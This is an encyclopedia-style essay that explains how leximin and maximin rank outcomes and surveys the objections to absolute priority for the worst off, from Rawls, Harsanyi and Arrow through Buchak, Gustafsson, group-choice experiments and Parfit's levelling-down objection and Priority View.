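# Critiques of leximin and of absolute priority for the worst off

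## How maximin and leximin rank outcomes

Leximin ranks outcomes by how well off people are in them. It ranks one outcome above another if the worst-off person in the first is better off than the worst-off person in the second. If they are equally well off, it compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the formal study of how to derive a judgement about a group from its members' welfare or preferences. It developed in connection with John Rawls's work on justice in the 1960s and 1970s, and several of the best-known objections to it were first made against Rawls.

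Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, compares possible outcomes for the same people, a subject he calls the ethics of distribution. He assumes that we know how well off each person would be in each outcome and asks which outcome is better. He uses numbers to represent welfare, and stipulates that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit however well off its recipient already is. The units are therefore not sums of money, since a thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

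### Three rules and three outcomes

We order the people in an outcome from worst off to best off and write w₁ for the welfare of the worst off, w₂ for that of the next, and so on to wₙ for the best off.

- **Maximin** compares only w₁. The outcome with the higher w₁ is better, and if w₁ is the same in both, they tie.
- **Leximin** starts with w₁ and moves up the line until it reaches a rank at which the two outcomes differ. The outcome with the higher figure at that rank is better. They tie only if they match at every rank.
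- **Average utilitarianism** compares (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)/n. With a fixed number of people this gives the same ranking as the sum.

Three outcomes for three people are enough to pull the rules apart.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Lowest | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 102 | 34 |

Maximin ranks A and B equally, because the lowest figure in both is 3, and puts C last. Leximin also puts C last, but it ranks B above A because their lowest and middle figures are equal and B's highest figure is 9, compared with 3 in A. Average utilitarianism ranks C first, then B, then A.

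The tie between A and B is a problem for maximin. B is better than A for one person and worse for nobody, so by the Pareto principle B is the better outcome. Sen points out in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) that maximin can violate this principle but leximin cannot. This is the main technical reason for preferring leximin.

Both rules compare welfare levels by rank, regardless of who holds each rank. Suppose three people have welfare (4, 1, 7) in outcome A and (2, 7, 3) in outcome B. The second person is worst off in A, and the first person is worst off in B. Leximin sorts the figures into (1, 4, 7) for A and (2, 3, 7) for B, and prefers B because 2 is greater than 1.

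C ranks last under both maximin and leximin, however much its better-off people gain. It would still rank last if each 50 were replaced with fifty million, or if person 1 had 2.99 instead of 2. This ranking reflects absolute priority, under which any gain to the worst off outweighs any loss to people who stay better off.

Absolute priority looks milder when only two people are involved, and d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) start from such a case in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Two people's interests conflict over a pair of outcomes, while everyone else is equally well off in both. One of the two is worse off than the other in both outcomes. Under the paper's equity condition, which d'Aspremont and Gevers call extremist, the outcome that is better for that person always ranks higher. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with the Pareto principle,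 a requirement that names make no difference, and a requirement that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on people's welfare in those two.

The outcomes above show how the condition extends from two people to many. Moving from C, (2, 50, 50), to (2.5, 3, 50) gives person 1 half a unit and takes 47 from person 2. The condition favors this move because person 1 is worse off than person 2 both before and after it. For the same reason, it favors moving next to (2.9, 3, 3), where person 1 gains 0.4 and person 3 loses 47. The last step, to A at (3, 3, 3), makes person 1 better off and nobody worse off, so it is an improvement under the Pareto principle. Anyone who accepts each step must rank A above C. With a million people at 50, the argument would take more steps but lead to the same ranking.

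Sen thinks leximin's "least acceptable feature" appears when it is extended from two people to many. In a 1977 paper quoted by Gilardone (2011) in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, he grants that priority for the worse off is appealing when two people's interests conflict, but finds it much less appealing when one person's interest goes against everyone else's, "perhaps a billion of them".

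### Who introduced the lexical version

D'Aspremont and Gevers credit Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) with defining the leximin principle, in relation to Rawls's work. A year later, in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) set out a "lexical difference principle", which first maximises the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, if that is equal, the welfare of the second worst off, and so on up to the best off. His footnote there cites a note on page 138 of Sen's book.

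It is unclear who thought of the rule first. Gilardone reports that Sen, Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow taught a course on social justice together at Harvard in 1968, and Sen recalled that Rawls had read his manuscript from beginning to end. Sen cites both books for the rule. Sen (1974) still called it "the lexicographic version of the Rawlsian maximin rule". He shortened this to "leximin" in 1976, explaining that he did so for brevity.

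### Rawls's argument from behind the veil

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they had to decide once and for all without knowing who in it they would be. He calls this situation the original position, and the ignorance the veil of ignorance. People behind the veil don't know their class, social status, share of natural abilities or conception of a good life, but they do know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies work.

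To explain how such people might reason, Rawls borrows a rule from decision theory, also called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. He illustrates it with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars, for three decisions under three possible circumstances.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
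| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The rule selects the third decision because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the worst outcomes of the other two are losses of $700 and $800. If the three circumstances are equally likely, maximising expected money leads to the same choice, since the third decision has an expected gain of about $633 and each of the others about $433. But if circumstance 1 has only a one-in-ten chance and the other two are equally likely, the second decision has an expected gain of $865, compared with $680 for the third. The case for following the rule therefore depends heavily on whether the chooser has any probabilities to use.

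Rawls acknowledges that the maximin rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide" to choice under uncertainty. He argues that it becomes plausible when the chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of likelihoods, cares little for gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and could face hardly acceptable results under the other options. The case for the rule is strongest when all three conditions are met to the highest degree, and Rawls holds that the original position comes very close to this.

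The veil excludes all but the vaguest knowledge of probabilities. The parties cannot tell what their society is like or what their place in it is. They cannot even list the possible circumstances, which is why Rawls speaks only of an analogy with the maximin rule. They must also be able to justify their choice to their descendants, which is another reason not to base it on a guess. Here the argument differs from average utilitarianism. Arrow (1973) explains in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had already used a veil of this kind, but gave each person an equal chance of being anyone, and so arrived at maximising the sum of utilities.

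Rawls argues that his principles of justice guarantee a satisfactory minimum, so there may be little reason to try for more. Other conceptions of justice, he argues, might permit intolerable results. His example is the claim that the principle of utility could, under some conditions, justify slavery or serfdom, or at least serious violations of liberty, for the sake of greater social benefits. He does not try to settle whether this claim is true, but he thinks it is unwise, if not irrational, to take the risk when a satisfactory minimum is available.

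*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) describes how this rule of choice leads to a principle of justice. A person who follows the rule must judge every set of institutions as if they were certain to end up in its worst position. This leads to the difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to be of the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

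The most powerful part of the argument concerns slavery and lost liberties, but a separate principle protecting liberty would rule those out whatever happened to income, so the difference principle has rather less support than it first seems to have. Rawls (1999) more or less concedes this in the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, where he writes that he would now make two comparisons. The first is between his whole set of principles and average utility. In the second, average utility replaces only the difference principle, and the liberties and opportunities stay in place. He still favours the difference principle in the second comparison, but calls the case for it "less evident" and doubts that it will ever be as strong as the case for the principles that come before it.

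Rawls also came to dislike using the same name for the criterion of fair distribution and the rule for choice under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that they are "two very different things" and offers reasons for the criterion that do not rest on the rule. So an example of foolish caution in one person's private choices damages the argument from the original position, but does not by itself show that priority for the worst off is a bad way to rank distributions.

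### What the difference principle covers

Leximin, as defined above, ranks any outcomes for any group of people. The difference principle is much narrower in scope. It applies to what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, the main institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Rawls says that his principles do not determine, in the abstract, whether one division of a given stock of goods among known individuals is better than another.

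Rawls compares the prospects of representative members of broad social groups. He suggests defining the least advantaged roughly, either as everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or as everyone with less than half the median. He assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range, and sets aside questions of health care as hard cases that might distract from the main problem. This exclusion will matter because some of the most familiar cases used against him are medical.

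Rawls compares people's prospects by an index of primary goods rather than by welfare. Primary goods are things that a rational person is supposed to want whatever else they want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) jokes that everyone except Rawls attributes to Rawls the criterion of judging outcomes by the utility of the worst off. Gilardone observes that leximin in terms of utility is largely Sen's adaptation.

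Two principles take priority over the difference principle, so a gain to the poorest cannot justify violating either. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with similar talents and motivation have similar prospects whatever class they were born into.

Even here, Rawls prefers the simple form to the lexical one. In the revised edition he calls the lexical version unlikely to be relevant, because when the better off can gain a lot, there will surely be some way to improve the position of the less advantaged too, so the choice between A and B should not come up. Boyer goes further and argues that maximin, leximin and the difference principle are three separate rules. On this reading, the difference principle permits an increase in inequality only when everyone gains, so it would rule out a move from A to B, which leximin would allow even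 though only the richest person gains.

The narrow scope also gives Rawls a reply to an objection he raises against himself. It seems extraordinary, he admits, that the justice of giving the better placed another billion dollars should depend on whether the least favoured gain or lose a penny. He illustrates the same difficulty with a choice between two options, one yielding either 0 or n and the other either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second, since 1/n is more than 0, yet this is irrational when n is large enough. Rawls replies that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities. He argues that, with equal liberties and open positions in place, higher prospects for the better off will keep improving those of the worst off, at least up to a point, and choices like the one about the penny will not arise.

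That answer doesn't defend leximin as a general welfare rule, even if it defends the difference principle. A general welfare rule has to rank A against C whether or not any society could face that choice, so critics can use cases as small or contrived as they like.

Is absolute priority acceptable when the worst off gain very little and people above them lose a great deal, or should benefits to the worse off get extra weight without absolute priority, as Parfit's Priority View proposes? Does the rule favour harming the better off when nobody gains? Comparing A and B partly answers this. Maximin ranks them equally, so taking six units from person 3 in B and throwing them away makes the outcome no worse under maximin, but it does make it worse under leximin. The examples also stipulated everyone's welfare in A, B and C. Applying leximin requires knowing only who is better off than whom, but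 can anyone know even that about real people?

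## Harsanyi's and Arrow's cases against absolute priority

### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi opens his critique with a choice that affects only the person making it. Someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying, and the plane might crash. The maximin rule compares options by their worst possible outcomes. Dying in a crash is worse than having a bad job, so anyone who follows the rule has to stay in New York, however small the risk and however good the Chicago job.

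Suppose death has a utility of 0, the New York job 60 and the Chicago job 100. If the chance of a crash is p, the expected utility of flying is 100(1 − p), which is more than 60 if p is below 40%. A maximin chooser refuses to fly at any risk above zero, even one in a million. So does a leximin chooser, since the two options have different worst results and there is no tie to break.

A utility of 60 for the New York job is unrealistic, because almost nobody would board a plane with a 39% chance of crashing to get a better job. These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which economists work out from a person's choices between gambles, so someone who would accept a risk of at most one in a thousand has a utility of 99.9 for the New York job. Harsanyi needs only the assumption that some risk is small enough to take. He points out that someone who accepted no risk, however small, could never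 cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity because it lets behaviour depend entirely on a possible disaster, however unlikely. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, thinks this is the real disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. According to Daskal, Rawls's most natural defence is to reject continuity and hold that some losses are so much worse than others that no ordinary benefit justifies any risk of them. Daskal allows that this defence might support part of Rawls's principle of liberty but argues that it fails for the difference principle.

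Rawls could accept everything Harsanyi says about the flight, since he never recommended maximin for everyday decisions and the traveller has some idea how often planes crash. Harsanyi replies that the original position is only useful if the people in it follow a rule that works well under uncertainty. He adds that maximin leads to sensible choices only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same ones, as in Rawls's own table if the circumstances are equally likely.

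### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi keeps the veil and changes the rule. In his version, a person judges two social systems morally by choosing between them as if they had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n people in the society. If those people have utilities u₁ to uₙ, the expected utility of a system is

u₁/n + u₂/n + … + uₙ/n,

which is just the average. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore choose the system with the highest average. In the earlier example, outcome C offers one chance in three of 2 and two chances in three of 50, worth 34 altogether, which is its average.

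Rawls objects to using probabilities that rest on no evidence, but Harsanyi thinks nobody can avoid them. Suppose someone offers you either $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. It would be silly to refuse both, and whichever you pick, you act as if that result were at least as likely as the other. In the same way, he argues, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off member of society, and nothing could justify a probability that high. Harsanyi also uses Rawls's point about descendants against him, arguing that anyone except the worst off could complain about an ancestor who voted to give the worst off undue priority, especially if the person complaining was denied a life-saving drug as a result.

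The equal chances can also express a moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight. Rawls's complaint about missing evidence has less force against this reading, but the calculation still requires some facts. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, examines a version in which the parties must know how many people each principle would put in each social class. For example, a person who knew that C had a class at 2 and a class at 50, but not that the second was twice as large, might give the classes equal chances and value C at 26 instead of 34. Weithman doubts that anyone could have this information for every available principle, and argues that the moral ideals behind Rawls's original position would exclude it anyway.

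### The antibiotic and the mathematics lessons

Unlike the job offer, Harsanyi's next cases are about ranking distributions, so they bear directly on absolute priority.

Harsanyi's example against the difference principle is a doctor who has two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. He thinks the difference principle requires the doctor to treat the cancer patient, who is "obviously the less fortunate", while common sense and utilitarianism favor treating the patient who would return to normal health.

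It is not obvious that leximin agrees with the difference principle as he reads it. Suppose the otherwise healthy patient is 50 and would live to 80, and the cancer patient is 40 and would live to 41, rounding the few months up to a year. The table gives the otherwise healthy patient's figure first.

| Measure of welfare | Treat the otherwise healthy patient | Treat the cancer patient | Leximin's choice |
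|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life left | (30, 0) | (0, 1) | The otherwise healthy patient |
| Years in the whole life | (80, 40) | (50, 41) | The cancer patient |

If welfare is remaining life, whoever goes without the drug dies at once, so the lowest figure is 0 in both outcomes and maximin ranks them equally. Leximin then compares the next-lowest figures and favors treating the otherwise healthy patient, because 30 is more than 1. Harsanyi seems to have asked who is less fortunate before anyone gets the drug, but both rules compare people's positions in the outcomes, where whoever goes without it is worst off.

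His verdict does follow if we measure welfare over whole lives, because 41 is more than 40. One patient then gains a year while the other loses thirty, which is as hard to accept as Harsanyi says. But the verdict depends little on the cancer. If the cancer patient were 70 and the other patient 20, leximin would treat the 20-year-old on either measure. The case works only when the person who benefits less from the drug also has the worse life overall.

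The education case does not need this repair. Two people have everything they need materially, and their society has some resources left over that it cannot divide. It could teach higher mathematics to the first person, who has exceptional ability and badly wants to learn, or give special training to the second, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn something small, such as tying shoelaces, and get some minor satisfaction from it. Harsanyi assumes that the second person is worse off either way. If the lessons lead to welfare levels of (90, 30) and the training to (70, 31), leximin ranks the training higher, and would still do so if the lessons raised the first person to 9,000.

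Harsanyi then considers a large society in which a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe intellectual disability, but paying for it would mean denying higher education to some of the most gifted students. Absolute priority requires the treatment no matter how many students lose their education or how much they wanted it.

Rawls defends such priorities by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi finds this forced, because we use someone as a means when we use their body, abilities or perhaps property for other people's purposes, whereas here one person merely fails to get resources to which they had no prior right. If that did count, he says, it would count even more against sacrificing someone's important need to someone else's trivial one. Arrow similarly asks why Rawls's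 system, which puts the talents of the more able to work for the less able, doesn't use people as means. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, finds Rawls's answer in his idea of reciprocity. The better off depend on everyone's cooperation, and their position already compensates them with advantages to which nobody had a prior claim. That might justify asking more of them than of the worst off, but it is much harder to see how it could justify asking them to give up however much would help the worst off.

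### Arrow's medical procedure and the replies

Arrow's own example involves much greater losses. Some medical procedures could keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at such expense that everyone else ends up in poverty. Suppose such a procedure raises the patients' welfare from 0 to 1 and lowers everyone else's from 50 to 2. Maximin and leximin both favour it, because it raises the lowest level of welfare. Unlike in the antibiotic case, saving the patients doesn't mean letting anyone else die. If we count welfare over whole lives, though, maximin and leximin favour the procedure only if the patients' lives have gone worse than everyone else's, which rules out a 90-year-old who has had a long and happy life.

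Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and that he did not mean it for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Harsanyi quotes this reply in a postscript and calls it singularly inept. He argues that we can also ask whether a country's health spending should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a question that affects several hundred thousand people. We can ask the same about its education budget. He asks whether there is some number of people above which the basic principles of morality change.

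Harsanyi is right that the size of a case makes no difference. Rawls has a better defence in his exclusion of health care and mental capacity, and Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, calls the use of maximin and leximin to divide health care only loosely Rawlsian. But leximin doesn't exclude these, so anyone who proposes it has to accept what it implies in Harsanyi's larger cases as well as his small ones.

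Rawls's other reply is that such extreme conflicts will not arise, because welfare levels in a society are close-knit and rise together. Arrow thinks this is clearly false. A government can help the rich at the expense of the poor by cutting both income tax for high earners and welfare payments. He also argues that if welfare levels were close-knit, maximin and maximising the sum would recommend the same policies, so there would be no practical reason to prefer Rawls's principle.

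This second point needs qualifying, because the welfare of the poor and the rich may rise together only up to a point. Suppose a top tax rate of 100% leaves poor and rich at (2, 2), because the rich stop working and there is nothing to redistribute. A rate of 70% gives (10, 40) and a rate of 50% gives (9, 60). Cutting the rate from 100% to 70% helps everyone, so it is an improvement under both rules. A further cut to 50% takes one unit from the poor and gives the rich twenty, which is an improvement under average utilitarianism but not under maximin. Harsanyi thinks that the difference over tax may often be small. If a study based on maximin recommended a top rate of 50%, he would expect average utilitarianism to recommend a slightly lower one. He accepts maximin as an approximation here, since it requires less detailed information about people's utilities, but he rejects it as a basic principle.

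### Maximin as unlimited aversion to risk

Arrow also shows that maximin is an extreme case of the average utilitarianism that Rawls rejects. Let U be any positive measure that ranks a person's possible positions correctly when there is no risk. For any positive number a, the function −U^(−a) ranks them in the same order, but a person who maximises its expected value is more cautious the larger a is. Behind Harsanyi's veil, with an equal chance of being anyone, that person ranks societies in the same order as

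W = (U₁^(−a) + U₂^(−a) + … + Uₙ^(−a))^(−1/a).

If m is the lowest welfare figure, the worst-off person contributes m^(−a) to the sum, and nobody contributes more. The sum is therefore at least m^(−a) and at most n times m^(−a). Raising everything to the power −1/a reverses the inequalities, so W lies between n^(−1/a) × m and m. As a grows, n^(−1/a) approaches 1 and W approaches m, the only figure that matters under maximin.

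Applied to A (3, 3, 3), B (3, 3, 9) and C (2, 50, 50), the formula gives these values.

| a | W for A | W for B | W for C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.85 | C, B, A |
| 2 | 1.73 | 2.06 | 2.00 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 2.08 | 2.37 | 2.00 | B, A, C |

At a = 3 the ranking is the same as leximin's. A and B both approach 3 as a grows, so maximin ties them, but B stays ahead at every finite a. This fits a claim by Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs that Rawls's argument leads to the lexical version of his principle. *Original position arguments and social choice under ignorance* (De Coninck and Van De Putte, 2023) discusses this claim.

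Rejecting C, where the worst-off person has a third less welfare than in A, takes little caution. But leximin also ranks A above (2.99, 50, 50), and the formula gives the same ranking only if a is above about 329. A person that cautious would turn down two chances in three of any gain, however large, to avoid one chance in three of slipping from 3 to 2.99. Maximin is more cautious still, since it rules out the gamble however small the chance of the loss.

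### Do the utilities already include attitudes to risk?

Rawls complained that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities mainly express people's attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral importance. Harsanyi replies that the utilities show how much people care about things. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he infers that $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to them as $5 does. Arrow agrees with Harsanyi that the utilities already reflect aversion to risk, so average utilitarianism does not assume that people are neutral about risk, as Rawls thought it did.

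But choices between gambles can have more than one explanation. Suppose someone is indifferent between a middling life for certain and an even chance of a good life or a bad one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method places the middling life halfway between the other two. Its welfare may be halfway, or it may be well below that and the person accepts it in place of the gamble because they dislike risk. We can't tell which from further choices between gambles. Daskal traces this objection to Sen's 1976 paper and notes that John Weymark and John Roemer later developed it. The philosopher John Broome has defended Harsanyi against it, though Weymark and others doubt that the defence works.

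If Harsanyi is right, the utilities already reflect people's fear of ending up badly off, so applying maximin to them counts that fear twice. If Sen is right, the average of these utilities may not be average welfare, and choice behind Harsanyi's veil could favour the worse off quite strongly, as the formula does at a = 2 or 3. On either view, absolute priority follows only if people's aversion to risk has no limit.

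### Later arguments about choice behind the veil

A newer approach treats attitude to risk as separate from both utility and probability. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) counts the worst result of a gamble in full and then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious person might use the square of that chance as the weight. In the Chicago example, that person would fly if the risk of a crash were below about 22.5%, compared with 40% for someone who maximises expected utility. Maximin gives zero weight to any improvement that is less than certain. Buchak considers someone who always stays at home for fear of a road accident to be consistent but unreasonable.

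Buchak recommends more caution when we choose for other people than we need when we choose for ourselves. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder and you can't tell whether it's a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse, while ice is fairly safe either way. If you don't know what risks your acquaintance would take, you should use ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Behind the veil, Buchak therefore assigns everyone the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Combined with Harsanyi's equal chances, this leads to a rule that gives more weight to people lower in the ranking but some weight to everyone. If each chance is weighted by its square, A comes out at 3, B at about 3.7 and C at about 23.3. C would rank below A only if a two-in-three chance of 48 extra units had a weight of less than 1/48.

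Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that Buchak's method, when extended to uncertain prospects, can go against what every rational individual prefers and can guarantee a worse distribution. Chung describes another variation, in which Orri Stefánsson lets the parties prefer known chances to unknown ones and arrives at a form of egalitarianism. Because many small changes to the set-up lead to different principles, the veil may be unable to settle the matter, as Stefánsson suggests.

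Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the parties would reject the principle even if Rawls is right about probabilities. He claims that in some cases they can see that it is in nobody's interest, without any idea of how likely they are to be anyone in particular. A simple example shows how this could happen. Two people can have 3 each, or a fair coin can decide which of them gets 50 and which gets 2. Whoever you are, the coin gives you an even chance of 50 or 2, yet the difference principle selects 3 each if we apply it to how people end up. It selects the coin if we apply it to their prospects before the toss.

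Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson assumes a group should choose as a rational individual would, which is what opponents of utilitarianism deny. Chung (2021), in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, also rejects Gustafsson's conclusion, but in the 2022 paper he criticizes Rawls on different grounds. He argues that if people differ enough in their productive abilities, utilitarian institutions can leave every member of society with higher well-being than Rawls's principles would. This can be a problem only for principles that, like Rawls's, distribute something other than well-being, because leximin applied to well-being always ranks an outcome higher if it is better for everyone.

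### Experiments on which principle groups choose

Rawls's prediction about the original position is partly testable. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) put groups behind an experimental veil of ignorance to test whether they would agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income, and whether they would choose the difference principle. The groups overwhelmingly favoured a different principle, maximising average income subject to a guaranteed minimum. In the earlier example, this means choosing C if the minimum is 2 and B if it is 3.

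A later American experiment used a similar procedure with 470 people at two sites. They discussed four principles in groups of five, for about 19 minutes on average, and had up to four rounds of voting to reach a decision. Participants gave the guaranteed minimum an average rank of 1.59, where 1 is the top rank and 4 the bottom.

These results count against the idea that ordinary people behind a veil will settle on maximin. They don't show whether people ought to, since a unanimous group may still be too cautious or too reckless. The stakes are also much lower than Rawls had in mind. His parties are choosing for their whole lives and might end up with something intolerable, while laboratory subjects who do badly lose some money. When experimenters in Taiwan imposed a heavy penalty for losing primary goods, a clear majority followed the difference principle, and more than a third still followed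 it when the penalty was lower.

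## The levelling-down objection and Parfit's Priority View

In Harsanyi's and Arrow's cases, the better off lose a great deal so that somebody worse off can gain a little. The levelling-down objection is about losses that help nobody. Suppose some people can see and others are blind, and we could destroy the eyes of the sighted without helping the blind. Parfit (1997) asks in *Equality and Priority* whether the result would be good in any way.

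### What telic egalitarians have to accept

Parfit calls people telic egalitarians if they believe that it is in itself bad for some people to be worse off than others. If they are right, ending an inequality must make things better in one way, however it is done. On their view, blinding the sighted would be in one way better because it would end an inequality, even though it would be worse for some people and better for nobody.

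Telic egalitarians claim only that blinding people to make everyone equal would be better "in one way." They usually care about how well off people are as well as about equality, so they can say that it would be wrong and would make things much worse overall. To disagree with them, we have to claim that nothing about it would be good. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but he would not blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters."

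Parfit does not always object to taking eyes from the sighted. He imagines that all children are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and that surgeons always transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the other. He is inclined to think this policy would be justified, since the blind twin gains so much.

Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection. They think we should sometimes aim for equality for a reason other than making the outcome better, such as people's claim to fair shares. They can say that we have a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the worse off.

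O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that dividing egalitarianism into telic and deontic views leaves out its most plausible form, which holds that inequality is bad because it creates stigma, servility and domination. But if making the rich worse off frees the poor from any of these, it benefits the poor, and the measure of their welfare should rise. The levelling-down objection concerns cases in which that measure stays the same.

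### How the rules rank a loss that helps nobody

Suppose two people are at (100, 200) and the second falls to 100, leaving (100, 100).

- **Telic egalitarianism** finds something good in the fall, though most telic egalitarians would call it worse overall.
- **Maximin** ranks the two outcomes equally.
- **Leximin** ranks (100, 100) lower.
- **The Priority View** also ranks it lower, since somebody has lost and nobody has gained.

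So the objection does not refute leximin. It somewhat weakens maximin, which gives no reason to blind the sighted but can't explain why we shouldn't.

Leximin prefers (101, 101) to (100, 1,000,000). This resembles levelling down because the better-off person ends up level with the other, but the worse-off person gains a unit. It seems wrong that this gain of one unit should outweigh a loss of 999,899. That is an objection to absolute priority, and it would be just as serious in a choice between (101, 500) and (100, 1,000,000), where neither outcome is equal.

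### Three answers in Rawls

Rawls's position on such losses is less clear. In an appendix to *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit considers a choice between leaving two people equally well off and making one of them better off without making the other worse off. He finds three different answers in *A Theory of Justice*.

Rawls writes that an equal distribution is preferable unless another would make both people better off, so the unequal outcome is worse. Boyer reads the difference principle the same way. But Rawls's diagram for the same case shows the two outcomes as equally good, as they are under maximin. A few pages later, he says the difference principle is compatible with efficiency, which implies that the unequal outcome is better, as under leximin.

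Parfit takes the last of these to be Rawls's true view, although fewer passages support it. Rawls states the lexical version explicitly, and his main argument leads to it. People behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be among the better off, so they have good reason to allow a gain that harms nobody. Rawls also says that they want as high an absolute score as possible and don't care whether others score higher or lower. Some passages seem to forbid any inequality that doesn't help the worst off, but Parfit suggests that Rawls may be assuming there that everyone's prospects rise and fall together, in which case any such inequality must harm the worst off.

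On this reading, Rawls cares about how well off the worst off are, not about how they compare with others. Parfit asks why the smallest gain to them should count for infinitely more than much greater gains to other people. He finds this "implausibly extreme" if it does not rest on some concern for equality, even for a principle that applies only to the basic structure of society and to representative members of groups.

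He thinks equality has to come back in to explain it, and he mentions a defence by the philosopher Brian Barry. In this defence, we begin with equal shares because the natural talents and other luck that would make shares unequal are morally arbitrary. We then allow departures from equality as long as they are not worse for the worst off, which in effect gives the worst off a veto.

This defence supports only a principle weaker than leximin. Suppose equal shares would give (100, 100) and the alternatives are (101, 1,000,000) and (102, 103). Both alternatives are better for everyone than equality, so a veto on departures from equality rules out neither. Leximin chooses (102, 103), and defending that choice requires giving the worst off a veto over moves from one unequal outcome to another. Anyone who explains the veto by saying that inequality is bad in itself must also answer the levelling-down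 objection, which leximin on its own avoids.

### The Priority View

Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. It does not value equality in itself. Nor does it give the worse off absolute priority, so a large enough benefit to somebody better off can outweigh a smaller one to somebody worse off.

Parfit uses an analogy to explain how the Priority View differs from egalitarianism. People find it harder to breathe at high altitudes, and they would find it just as hard if nobody else existed. In the same way, a benefit to someone at 10 matters more than the same benefit to someone at 80 because 10 is a low level, and it would matter just as much if the person at 80 had never lived.

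A common way to write the Priority View is to give each person's welfare u a value v(u) that rises with u, but by less for each further unit, and then add up the values. Average utilitarianism corresponds to v(u) = u. Parfit doesn't choose a formula. He thinks there may not always be a precise answer to how large a benefit to the better off must be to outweigh a benefit to the worse off.

Telic egalitarians, deontic egalitarians and prioritarians respond differently to Parfit's Divided World example. In it, nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and the two halves of humanity don't know about each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. The unequal world has the higher average, 150, but many people would still prefer the equal one. A telic egalitarian can say that the inequality is bad even though it has no effects. A deontic egalitarian has no objection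 to the inequality, since nobody has treated anyone unfairly. A prioritarian can say that the 45 units gained by people at 100 matter more than the 55 lost by people at 200.

Whether they do matter more depends on v. If v is the square root, the unequal world ranks higher, with an average value of 12.07 against 12.04 for the equal world. If v is the natural logarithm, the equal world ranks higher, with 4.98 against 4.95. In the earlier lecture, Parfit put everyone in the equal world at 140 instead of 145, and at that level the unequal world ranks higher even with the logarithm. Leximin ranks the equal world higher at 145, 140 and 101.

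### Must something be bad for somebody?

The levelling-down objection is Parfit's main reason for moving from telic egalitarianism to the Priority View. Temkin thinks the objection gets most of its force from what he calls the Slogan, the principle that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it isn't worse for anyone in any respect. He argues against the Slogan by imagining an afterlife in which everyone does better than they deserve and sinners do better than saints. This may be worse for nobody than an afterlife in which everyone gets what they deserve, yet many people would think something about it was bad. If justice can be good without being good for anyone, perhaps equality can too.

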